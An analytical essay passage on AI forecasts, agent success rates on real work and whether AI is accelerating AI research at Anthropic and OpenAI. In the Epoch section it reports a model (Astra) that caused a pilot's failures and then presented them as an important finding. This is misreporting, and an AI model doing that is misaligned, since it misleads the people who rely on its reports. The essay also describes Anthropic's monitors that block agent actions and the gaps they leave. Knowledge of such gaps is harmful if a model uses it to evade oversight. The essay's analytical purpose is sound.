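If "the code" means all the code programmers produce, the first prediction failed. In June 2026, Amodei still claimed only that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies", and the share was presumably lower at companies that don't build AI. At Anthropic, AI wrote more than 80% of merged code (code accepted into the company's shared software) in May 2026. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) still gave "more than 80%" at the end of November. The true share could have been above 90% by then, but nothing suggests that it was in September 2025, when Greenblatt thought AI probably wrote a majority of Anthropic's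 committed code.

He called the result "somewhat complicated" because AI's share depends on which code one counts. Suppose that in one week a team merges 1,000 lines of code, 800 of them written by AI, and AI also writes 2,000 lines of scripts that the team runs once and deletes. AI wrote 80% of the merged code but 93% of all the code, so Amodei's prediction would be true only by the second count. Developers would also have to decide how to count lines that AI drafted and a person rewrote, or that a person began and AI completed.

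None of these counts measures how much more a company gets done. According to Redwood Research, some of Anthropic's staff estimated in autumn 2025 that Claude made them only 20% to 40% faster, when it was already writing much of their code. Suppose engineers spend a quarter of their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that. This saves them 22.5% of their week, so they work about 1.3 times as fast, which is consistent with those estimates. They still spend the other three-quarters of their time deciding what to build, reviewing the results and talking to colleagues. AI can help with those activities too, but the share of code it writes doesn't measure that help.

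Amodei's second prediction had probably not come true by March, since Anthropic's figure in May 2026 was 80%, not "essentially all". But it is harder to call a failure because he said only that the world "may" reach that point and gave no probability, so the prediction is compatible with either outcome.

### Agents in the workforce and the research intern

Altman wrote on his blog in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and "materially change the output of companies". The first part was easy to meet, since programmers did give work to coding agents in 2025 and a single company doing so would arguably be enough. The second part is more demanding, but Altman didn't say how many companies he meant or how large a change would be material. A 30% gain for engineers at Anthropic might qualify, while the agents that were supposed to run everyday errands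 attracted few users that year. Because Altman wrote "may", his statement would not have been wrong even if no agents had appeared.

OpenAI set a firmer date, September 2026, for its AI research intern, and announced on time that it had succeeded by its own metrics. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's figure that in mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 "agent-workdays of effort" for every workday of human labour. This figure shows heavy use of agents but doesn't measure their results. If a researcher runs three agents all day and discards what two of them produce, the ratio is still three to one.

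Other evidence supports the claim better. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's researchers gave agents longer and more complex tasks as 2026 went on, and the agents took over some troubleshooting that internal support teams used to do. In METR's November tests, which focused on skills relevant to AI research, models such as Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a week. OpenAI's definition requires completing tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, so METR's result suggests that this part is realistic, at least for tasks with a clear answer.

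It is less clear how independently the intern works. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved human help, and the several-day tasks in OpenAI's definition probably need more, because more can go wrong. The definition permits such help, but if a researcher spends several hours on it, the company gains much less from the finished task than its length suggests.

OpenAI met its deadline partly because it settled the definition only at the end. The final version dropped the 2025 condition that the intern significantly accelerate human researchers. OpenAI has since measured only a small increase in its own rate of progress, so it is doubtful that the intern met the earlier description, though "significantly" was vague enough that OpenAI could have claimed success anyway. OpenAI may not have weakened the wording deliberately, but it would have been better to publish the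 test in October 2025.

### AGI inside OpenAI by the end of 2026

TMTPost's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that in late August 2026, Altman said OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of the year it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said it was 80% of the way there.

Altman's statement has a clear deadline, but whether it comes true depends entirely on what he is willing to call AGI. Since the system would be internal, he could declare success without letting customers, regulators or competitors test it. TMTPost objects that OpenAI is measuring itself against a goal it set itself, and notes that Altman has called AGI declarations an irrelevant marketing term. It proposes a better test, based on OpenAI's charter, which would require OpenAI to have an internal system by the end of 2026 that clearly outperforms people on a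 broad, independently chosen set of economically valuable tasks. Astra's launch scores on office work were well short of that, although a later internal model could be better.

Chen's 80% is even harder to check because he gave no scale. If, for illustration, AGI required a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 160 hours, Astra would be 25% of the way there with a horizon of 40 hours. But AI developers often think in doublings, and Astra would have completed 11.2 of the roughly 13.2 doublings between one minute and 160 hours, or 85%. Both percentages describe the same system and goal, so "80% of the way" is little help in estimating how long the rest will take.

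### Hassabis's changing dates

Hassabis has moved his estimate for AGI earlier at least twice within a year. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* gives his statements:

| Date of statement | Estimate | Implied arrival of AGI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |
| May 2026 | Around 2030, or possibly sooner | About 2030 |
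| October 2026 | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

In the ten months between his first and last statements, his earliest date became about two years earlier and his latest about six years earlier. The two ranges don't overlap, so at least one will turn out to be wrong. The passage of time alone would have shortened "five to ten years" only to a little over four to nine, so he had changed his mind.

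Tom's Guide attributes part of Hassabis's growing confidence to progress with agents. But in an interview in April, he said researchers still had to solve other problems: models don't learn continuously from experience, lose track of information over long tasks, and make basic mistakes in reasoning. His definition requires every human cognitive ability, so better agents are not enough to meet it if any of these problems remains.

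Hassabis also acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously. That is a reason for some caution about his public dates, but it doesn't explain why they moved so far in ten months, since he had the same motive in December. His forecast will be easier to check than Altman's. If the best models still cannot learn continuously from experience at the end of 2029, the forecast will have been wrong by his own definition, however well they do at everything else.

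## How AI systems perform on real work inside organisations

Most definitions of AGI concern ordinary work, but METR measures time horizons on tasks that people wrote or chose for testing. Since September 2026, OpenAI and Google have published figures on how often AI agents finish real tasks at the two companies. Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, and the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, has tested them on projects that freelancers completed for pay. In all these settings, AI did much worse than one would expect from its time horizon.

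### Success rates at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI's researchers give coding agents work all day, so the company has a large record of real requests. In September, OpenAI published a chart of success rates from January to July, using an AI classifier to judge outcomes and task lengths. The chart left out any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, and a task could count as a success even if a human helped.

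In November, OpenAI revised the method and extended the series to October. The new headline figures cover tasks that agents completed on their own.

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates depend heavily on whether tasks completed with human help are counted. If agents complete 40 of 100 tasks, 22 of them with help, their success rate is 40% with those tasks included and 18% without them. Figures from September's report therefore aren't comparable with those from November's.

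The kind of work matters at least as much as its length. *Research acceleration* gives some of the rates below, and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives those for technical questions and building environments.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
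| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | 25% |

An agent that monitors a training run mostly watches for known signs of trouble, whereas code for running models has to fit a large existing system. Success rates show a similar but smaller difference across broader categories of work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

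OpenAI warns that part of the improvement since March may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026). Such changes can distort the trend in either direction. Suppose an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If half of its tasks are easy, it succeeds 60% of the time. A better agent completes 95% of easy tasks and 45% of hard ones, but researchers trust it with more hard tasks. If four-fifths of its tasks are hard, its success rate is only 55%. If researchers instead stop delegating tasks that agents tend to fail at, the rise in the success rate overstates how much the agents have improved.

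Work that a classifier counts as a success may also contain mistakes that nobody has found yet. TechRadar reports that mistakes in work that looks finished can take people a lot of effort to correct. Some of OpenAI's researchers told the company that agents produce "AI slop", which they have to review closely before using it in larger experiments.

Google published a similar chart with its model Gemini 4 Argon, but it covers only one period, so it shows a level and not a growth rate. Google concluded in the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that AI was automating some parts of AI research while people remained involved.

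### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam used data from OpenAI and Google to estimate how long a task their agents can complete 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. He then considered what one would expect from the same models based on METR's tests.

For this he used a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 15 points a year, the horizon doubles every four months. The horizons he estimated this way were about nine hours for OpenAI and six for Google, which were 33 and 41 times longer than the real ones.

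Naam had already adjusted OpenAI's figure upwards, because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks and because the agents' tools sometimes fail. If one task in ten is impossible, an agent that completes 72% of all tasks has completed 80% of the possible ones. This correction is reasonable for measuring the agent's ability, but an employer might prefer the uncorrected figure, since real work includes vague instructions and broken tools. Naam says the size of the adjustment does not change his main conclusions.

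The calculation below is a rough check using OpenAI's published rates. It places each group of tasks at the geometric midpoint of its time range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and draws METR's logistic curve through the two points.

| Horizon on OpenAI's tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

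The October figure for 80% success matches Naam's, but this is partly a coincidence, because his includes the upward adjustment and this one doesn't. The figures in the 80% row are also sensitive to small changes in the data, because they come from extending the curve far below two hours. If agents had completed 34% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 20 minutes and its doubling time about ten months.

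Still, the two rows suggest that agents have become much better at sometimes finishing long tasks, but not much better at reliably finishing short ones. Naam likewise finds slow growth in OpenAI's 80% horizon from June to October. The gap is smaller at 50% success, where METR's November result of about 40 hours is 18 times the 2 hours 13 minutes in the table.

### What could explain the gap

Much of the difference may come from whose times define the tasks. METR's testers come to each task without the background that an employee has. Naam reports that, by one estimate, an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than the generally skilled programmer whose time METR uses. A task that METR would rate at nine hours might then take an OpenAI researcher less than one. If OpenAI's classifier estimates how long tasks would take the company's own researchers, as seems likely, the two sets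 of hours aren't directly comparable.

This is the best reply to Naam, and he largely accepts it. He also credits *AI 2027* with saying in advance that AI performance on real work might lag well behind performance on METR's tasks. But even after applying the full factor of ten, a 3.3-fold gap remains at OpenAI and a 4.1-fold gap at Google.

Errors in the estimated lengths could explain some of the rest. Suppose an agent completes 95% of tasks that really take ten minutes and 45% of those that take three hours. If 30% of the tasks that the classifier labels as ten minutes actually take three hours, the agent will appear to complete only 80% of ten-minute tasks. Such random errors make the curve too flat, which shortens the 80% horizon much more than the 50% horizon. They would also make the 80% horizon grow too slowly, because better agents would still fail at the mislabelled tasks.

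Even if both explanations are correct, the gap may be more than measurement error. Real work is also messier than tasks that a program can score, and Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected. An agent could write code that passes every test it was given and still break another team's program.

The commentator Richard Hanania, who regards AI as a normal technology, cites Naam in reply to a critic who argued that extrapolating METR's horizons and the Epoch index "suggests very short timelines". Naam's data weaken that argument, but they don't show that growth has stopped. A forecaster could accept Naam's starting point of 16 minutes and still expect rapid progress.

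### How long a 33-fold gap would last

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, since log₂ 33 is 5.04. The time that real work needs to reach the level that benchmarks imply today is therefore:

Months to catch up = 5.04 × doubling time in months

The last column of the table assumes that the horizon on test tasks keeps doubling every 3.6 months, METR's latest figure.

| Doubling time on real work | Real work reaches the benchmark level of October 2026 | Gap in October 2027 |
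|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | April 2028 | 33-fold |
| 5 months | November 2028 | 63-fold |
| 7 months | September 2029 | About 100-fold |
| 12 months | Late 2031 | About 170-fold |
| 19 months | Late 2034 | About 215-fold |

In the top row, AI's performance on real work stays 18 months behind its performance on test tasks indefinitely. Someone who had predicted the effects of AI from METR's chart would then be right about the effects but expect them 18 months too early. In the lower rows, the delay keeps growing, so METR's chart becomes a steadily worse guide to work inside AI companies.

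If differences in expertise explain a factor of ten, the true gap at OpenAI is 3.3-fold, or 1.7 doublings. AI performance on real work would close that gap in about six months at the fastest of these rates, and in a year at a doubling time of seven months.

The gap also matters for Anthropic's definition of powerful AI, which includes week-long tasks. On tasks like OpenAI's, the time horizon at 80% reliability would have to double 7.2 times to grow from 16 minutes to a 40-hour week. It would reach that length in December 2028 if it doubled every 3.6 months, around the end of 2030 if every seven months, and in early 2038 if every 19 months. Seven months of data from one company are not enough to choose between these dates, especially when a change of one percentage point can nearly halve the doubling time.

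### Tasks from Epoch's staff

Epoch AI avoids the problem of task length by asking whether it would accept a model's work from an employee. Its *How close is AI to taking my job* proposed giving AI tasks that people regularly do at work and repeating the test as models improve. Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with his own job in February 2026. AI failed every task, though he didn't expect it to still fail them all by the end of the decade.

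In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff scored the results against a list of requirements they would apply to a colleague's work, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely automate the task. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the best average, at 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

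Epoch would have rejected or revised every result if a person had submitted it, so that score doesn't mean that AI could do 65% of the work. The requirements that models met may also have been the easier ones. For example, models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that someone could run.

In a pilot experiment on other models, Astra set the output limit too low for them to finish their answers, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. This single mistake would have misled readers who trusted the report, however well Astra had met the other requirements. Fable 5.1's main failure in graphic design was less harmful. It crammed so much into a chart that the point was hard to see, despite having many examples of Epoch's style.

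Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from the test because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. Removing solved tasks keeps the test useful but also lowers the average score. If the chart task had stayed as a twelfth task with equal weight and received full marks, the best score would have been about 68%.

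In November, Epoch tested six models, including two newer ones, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's employee standard, even though the two newest had the highest scores on Epoch's own capabilities index. This is good evidence that a high index score doesn't make a model a substitute for an employee. It is weaker evidence about other workplaces, because Epoch is a small research organisation with demanding standards. Scores for first drafts by Epoch's staff would also make the results easier to interpret, since colleagues send back one another's work too.

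### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of paid work, including architecture, 3D design, video, audio, data analysis and web applications. A professional has already completed each project for pay. Human evaluators compare the AI's version with the professional's, and the automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is at least as good.

Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the results:

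| System | Automation rate | Projects, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent when the index came out | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The total of 240 projects comes from a reader's comment on the article by Hong and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from that total. With so few projects, the 95% confidence interval for Fable 5 is wide, from about 11% to 20%. The rise from six projects to 38 is still far too large to be chance, but the newer models also had better harnesses, so the rise isn't all due to the models themselves. Anthropic has since released two newer versions of Fable, which may do better.

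The same commenter puts GPT-5's rate at 1.7%, or four projects. GPT-5 scored 57% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of cognitive abilities, so that score was clearly a poor guide to how much freelance work it could take over. The two results are compatible because a single weakness can make a project fail. Of the failures the commenter describes, 45.6% involved work below a professional standard and 35.7% involved incomplete or malformed files.

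The index probably understates how well AI does at office work, since many of its projects depend on seeing or hearing the result. Its all-or-nothing standard also hides partial success. If an architect can correct an AI's drawing in one hour instead of spending ten on a new one, the project counts as a failure even though the architect has saved nine hours.

### Developers with and without AI

METR ran a randomised trial in early 2025 to measure how AI affects programmers' speed. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. They took 19% longer when they could use it. Before the trial, they expected AI to reduce the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had reduced that time by 20%.

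The AI tools of early 2025 were much weaker than today's, so the slowdown itself is poor evidence of how current agents perform. The programmers' mistaken belief is more important, because it shows that people can misjudge even whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. AI may also have had less to contribute because the programmers already knew the projects well, which fits the idea that experts who know the context finish tasks unusually fast.

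METR started a larger trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Programmers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited programmers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so neither result alone establishes that AI saved time.

METR considered the new results unreliable, probably because they understated AI's benefit. Some programmers refused to join a trial in which they would have to do part of their work without AI. Others joined but held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. If AI halves the time one kind of task takes but doesn't speed up another, and programmers submit only the second kind, the trial will show no benefit. METR therefore decided to redesign the experiment.

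## Measuring whether AI speeds up AI research

Under their safety policies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide when their models need better protection based on how much AI speeds up AI development, rather than on tests of office work or freelance projects. If progress becomes twice as fast, a company has half as long to check each new model before staff use it to build the next one. That speedup should be easier to check than any definition of AGI, because it concerns one kind of work inside one company, but people who have studied the evidence disagree about whether Anthropic has met its own condition.

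### Thresholds in safety policies

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets the threshold where AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one, as 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains. The table compares this threshold with those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025).

| Company and level | Threshold | What the company should do |
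|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI makes two years of progress possible in one | Have security that can stop the best-resourced hackers, and monitor its own AI development |
| OpenAI: High | A model helps every researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 | Meet a high standard of security |
| OpenAI: Critical | AI research is fully automated, as shown by a superhuman research agent or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
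| Google DeepMind: acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past | Protect the model better against theft, and review the case that it is safe |
| Google DeepMind: automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | The same, with stronger protection |

OpenAI's High threshold concerns the help each researcher gets, while Anthropic's threshold concerns overall progress. A company could therefore reach OpenAI's High threshold even if a shortage of chips kept overall progress as slow as before. Google DeepMind's word "substantially" leaves open whether progress 1.3 times as fast would be enough. Part of OpenAI's Critical threshold is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time, which means progress five times as fast, so a company could reach Anthropic's threshold long before that part of OpenAI's.

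Anthropic itself decides whether it has reached its threshold, and it can rewrite the policy at any time. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, calls the current version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. He expects the most important parts to be a risk report published every three to six months and the power of Anthropic's leaders, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to veto large advances in capability.

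The first of those risk reports, from February 2026, argued that the danger from automated research was low. In a review that May, METR (2026) found that the argument did not adequately support this conclusion. One objection was that AI could greatly speed up research well before automating all of it. For example, if AI runs every experiment but people still choose which ones to run, research isn't fully automated, but it could be several times as fast.

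### What it means for Claude to "lead"

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's research AI does, on a scale from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from start to finish from a high-level instruction while people oversee it. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share of work Claude leads rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but it had not reached AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

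The increase from under 1% to 26% in six months may exaggerate how suddenly Claude improved, because a task enters the "leads" category once Claude can do most of its steps. If Claude could do 45% of the steps in many kinds of task in February and 55% in August, all of those tasks would move into the category after only a modest improvement.

Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI's work. If the ratings were consistently too high, the index would be too high, but its trend wouldn't change much. But if a newer model rated the later work and gave higher scores than its predecessor would have, the index would rise without any change in who did the research. People could check a random sample of the ratings to measure either error.

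The index doesn't convert directly into a speed-up either. If Claude's 26% of the work needed no human time, and AI didn't help with the rest, staff could do all the work 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). If AI also halved the time they needed for everything else, they would be 2.7 times as fast. Both calculations leave out the time people spend supervising Claude.

The work that remains with people may also matter more than its share of the total, because even flawless experiments add little to the next model if the idea behind them is bad. Anthropic writes in *When AI builds itself* that Claude already matches or outperforms skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but is much worse at choosing goals.

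The index shows why the policy asks for monitoring. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at the same time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring system checked each action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or over 21,000 out of more than a billion in a month. A second system reviews the agents' work afterwards, and it sent Anthropic's staff about 50 high-priority cases a week. These numbers don't count the harmful actions that both systems missed.

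### Code counts and staff surveys

Anthropic has also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions, this increase implies coding agents alone more than doubled individual researchers' output. Others at METR disagree.

A simple formula illustrates this kind of argument. If coding is a third of a researcher's job and the parts of the job can partly replace one another, eight times as much code multiplies research output by 8^(1/3), or 2. But Kwa's conclusion requires each line to be as useful as before. If AI uses twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the formula gives about 1.6.

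Staff estimates are much higher. Benjamin Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median Anthropic researcher thought Claude Opus 4.6 made them twice as productive, and that the average estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was fourfold. By October, users of the best internal model estimated a gain of about twelvefold.

METR treats these surveys as very weak evidence because people answered quickly and a faster researcher doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In its May review, METR had already criticised a similar survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Todd mentions a survey of 18 people, one of whom thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher.

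The survey figures are also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's overall progress. If a 12-fold increase in researchers' productivity made progress only 1.7 times as fast, each doubling of productivity would speed up progress by about 16%. Either chips and other constraints hold the researchers back a great deal, or the researchers overestimate how much AI helps them, and probably both are true. Programmers in METR's first trial also overestimated how much AI helped them.

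### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far better evidence than these surveys for the report it published on 5 November 2026. Its researchers worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews with key staff. According to thezvi, the researchers saw test scores for unreleased models, measures of how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, the computing power it used in each area, staff numbers, and records of who contributed to which advances. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Boston 25 News reports that METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

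METR estimates that Anthropic's progress in October 2026 is about twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within the team, though METR as a whole supported the estimate.

Some of the evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had published lower estimates shortly before this one, as the table shows.

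| Source | Date | Estimate of how much faster progress has become |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report | August 2026 | Less than 2 times |
| System card for Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| System card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | About 1.7 times |
| METR, from the AECI | November 2026 | 1.9 times |
| METR, from all its evidence | November 2026 | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 to 3 |

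A system card is the technical document a developer publishes with a new model. The rise in the figures over time doesn't mean that progress sped up further between September and November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the one for Haiku 5.5 because METR included new models that Anthropic had not released. Someone with only the public models could plausibly argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old rate.

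METR estimates that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. This estimate is very uncertain, but METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. Progress sped up at about the time that Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which is consistent with AI being a cause. According to 80,000 Hours, one researcher told METR that his colleagues had found promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But METR thinks that other causes played a large part at first, in late 2025.

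Outsiders can't check how METR arrived at 80%. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR had the right to disclose the removal and whether its findings depended on the missing material, and they did depend on it. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report's opening, includes the warning that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. The evidence may not have settled the matter anyway, since METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

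Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied the same day that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. According to ETV Bharat, he said the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because publishing them risks "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon, and points out that OpenAI has published much more. McCandlish's second reason is serious if the redacted material describes methods that work, but less convincing for totals, such as how many staff Anthropic had or how much it spent on agents, which would help outsiders judge the 80% without telling a rival what to build.

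### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Ajeya Cotra of METR, giving her own reading of the report, wrote that "it looks like the 'dramatic acceleration' threshold has already been crossed". The estimate of "about twice" supports her if one counts all of the acceleration. It supports her less if one counts only the part that AI caused:

Speed-up due to AI = 1 + AI's share × (total speed-up − 1)

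A total of 1.9 and a share of 80% give a factor of about 1.7, which is below 2. Lifland and colleagues used this factor. The table gives the factor for other totals and shares.

| Total speed-up | AI caused 60% of the increase | AI caused 80% | AI caused all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 1.9 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.25 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.0 |

If AI's share is 80%, the total has to reach 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2. If we use the confidence interval for the AECI figure to estimate probabilities, there is roughly a 40% chance that the total is above 2 and roughly a 20% chance that it is above 2.25. Neither chance is small, given that crossing the threshold is supposed to trigger protection against the world's best hackers.

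Even the 1.7 combines an average for the year since October 2025 (the 1.9) with a figure for the end of that year (the 80%). If AI caused only half of the increase over the whole year, its average contribution was 1.45.

A more basic ambiguity is whether "twice as fast" means compared with the past or compared with what progress would be now without AI. Anthropic's August report said that progress had sped up by less than a factor of 2 compared with the past. According to Benzinga (2026), it also said that research was not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Suppose that Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and now gain 19, which is 1.9 times as fast as before. If they would now gain 11.8 without AI, because Anthropic has more staff and money than before, AI makes progress 1.6 times as fast (19 ÷ 11.8). But if they would gain only 9 without AI, because researchers had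 already found the easy improvements, AI makes progress 2.1 times as fast, which is over the threshold of 2.

METR writes that a marked acceleration would be surprising because, given diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power, it would probably require a remarkable increase in other inputs. But its estimate that AI accounts for 80% of the increase implies that progress without AI would still be somewhat faster than before. If progress without AI would be slower than before, AI accounts for more than 100% of the increase.

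METR found that the data behind Anthropic's August statement of "less than a factor of 2" gave 1.97, so the statement was barely true. Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. On 2 November, it wrote in an amendment to its stock-market filing that none of its current models had crossed the threshold, but that its projections suggested this could happen soon. It admitted that it had failed to anticipate earlier accelerations and might fail again, according to *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*.

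On 1 December, 80,000 Hours reported that Anthropic had said in its latest filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on the current pace and what it expected from its next models. This doesn't necessarily contradict the November amendment, which covered only current models. Anthropic reportedly said it was evaluating the implications but did not say what it would do. If that is right, crossing the threshold has so far led to a review, although the policy had called for the protections to be ready by the time Anthropic reached it.

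### Other explanations for the acceleration

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano argue that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. Naam, who summarises their analysis, adds that it doesn't settle how much AI contributed. METR's finding about training compute doesn't rule out their explanation, because a company can also hire more people, buy more data and run more experiments. According to 80,000 Hours, METR replies that such causes may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted.

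The two explanations also overlap. When Anthropic pays for the chips that run 30,000 agents, an economist can record this as greater spending and METR can record the result as AI's contribution, and both would be correct. To separate the two, researchers can compare the result with what the same money would have achieved before the agents existed, when Anthropic could have spent it only on people and ordinary experiments. If it would have achieved half as much, about half of the gain from that spending is due to better AI.

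Toby Ord questions whether there was a lasting acceleration of that size. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. He estimates that without the jump, progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

Anthropic's index allows a rough check of Ord's figure. The trend up to Opus 4.6 was about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. At 1.9 times that trend, a year's progress is about 26 points. Subtracting the 5.8 points, on the assumption that they came from a larger training run, leaves about 20, or 1.5 times the old trend, which is close to Ord's figure. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released after Mythos Preview, was only one point above the old trend, which also supports Ord's figure. But Anthropic had been using stronger AI for months before it finished Mythos Preview, so some of the 5.8 points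 may have come from faster research, in which case subtracting all of them gives too low a figure.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that METR had based its conclusion mainly on other parts of its analysis, and that the index was the only part Anthropic hadn't redacted. METR agrees that the redacted evidence made it take the estimate more seriously. This gives only people who trust METR a good reason to discount Ord's objection.

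Another possible cause is the earlier arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined, and that these models were the best explanation. Reasoning models' scores rise two to three times as fast as those of other models, which could make METR's baseline too low. Suppose that Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in February 2025, when it released its first reasoning model, and then stayed at that speed. The average for March 2024 to October 2025 would include 11 slow months and 8 fast ones, so the following year would appear to be 1.4 times as fast without any further acceleration. METR accepts that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually slow. But it tried different statistical methods, benchmarks and sets of models, and nearly every version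 gave a figure of around two.

Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own earlier models. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that it had adapted its models less to the tests than its rivals had. Catching up is easier than leading because the follower knows what is possible and can sometimes copy how the leader did it. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected public data to cast doubt on METR's result, but the data convinced him of the result instead.

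All of these estimates concern tasks whose answers are easy to check. In another study, listed in METR's *Notes*, roughly half of the AI-written code changes that passed a benchmark's tests were too poor for the software's maintainers to accept. Benchmark scores can therefore overstate useful ability, but they misstate its growth rate only if the share of unacceptable work changes as models improve. METR also notes that the AECI can understate progress, because it has sometimes risen more slowly than AI's real-world effects. Scores in mathematics, for instance, have hardly accelerated, although AI has begun to solve famous open problems.

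### When the loop would sustain itself

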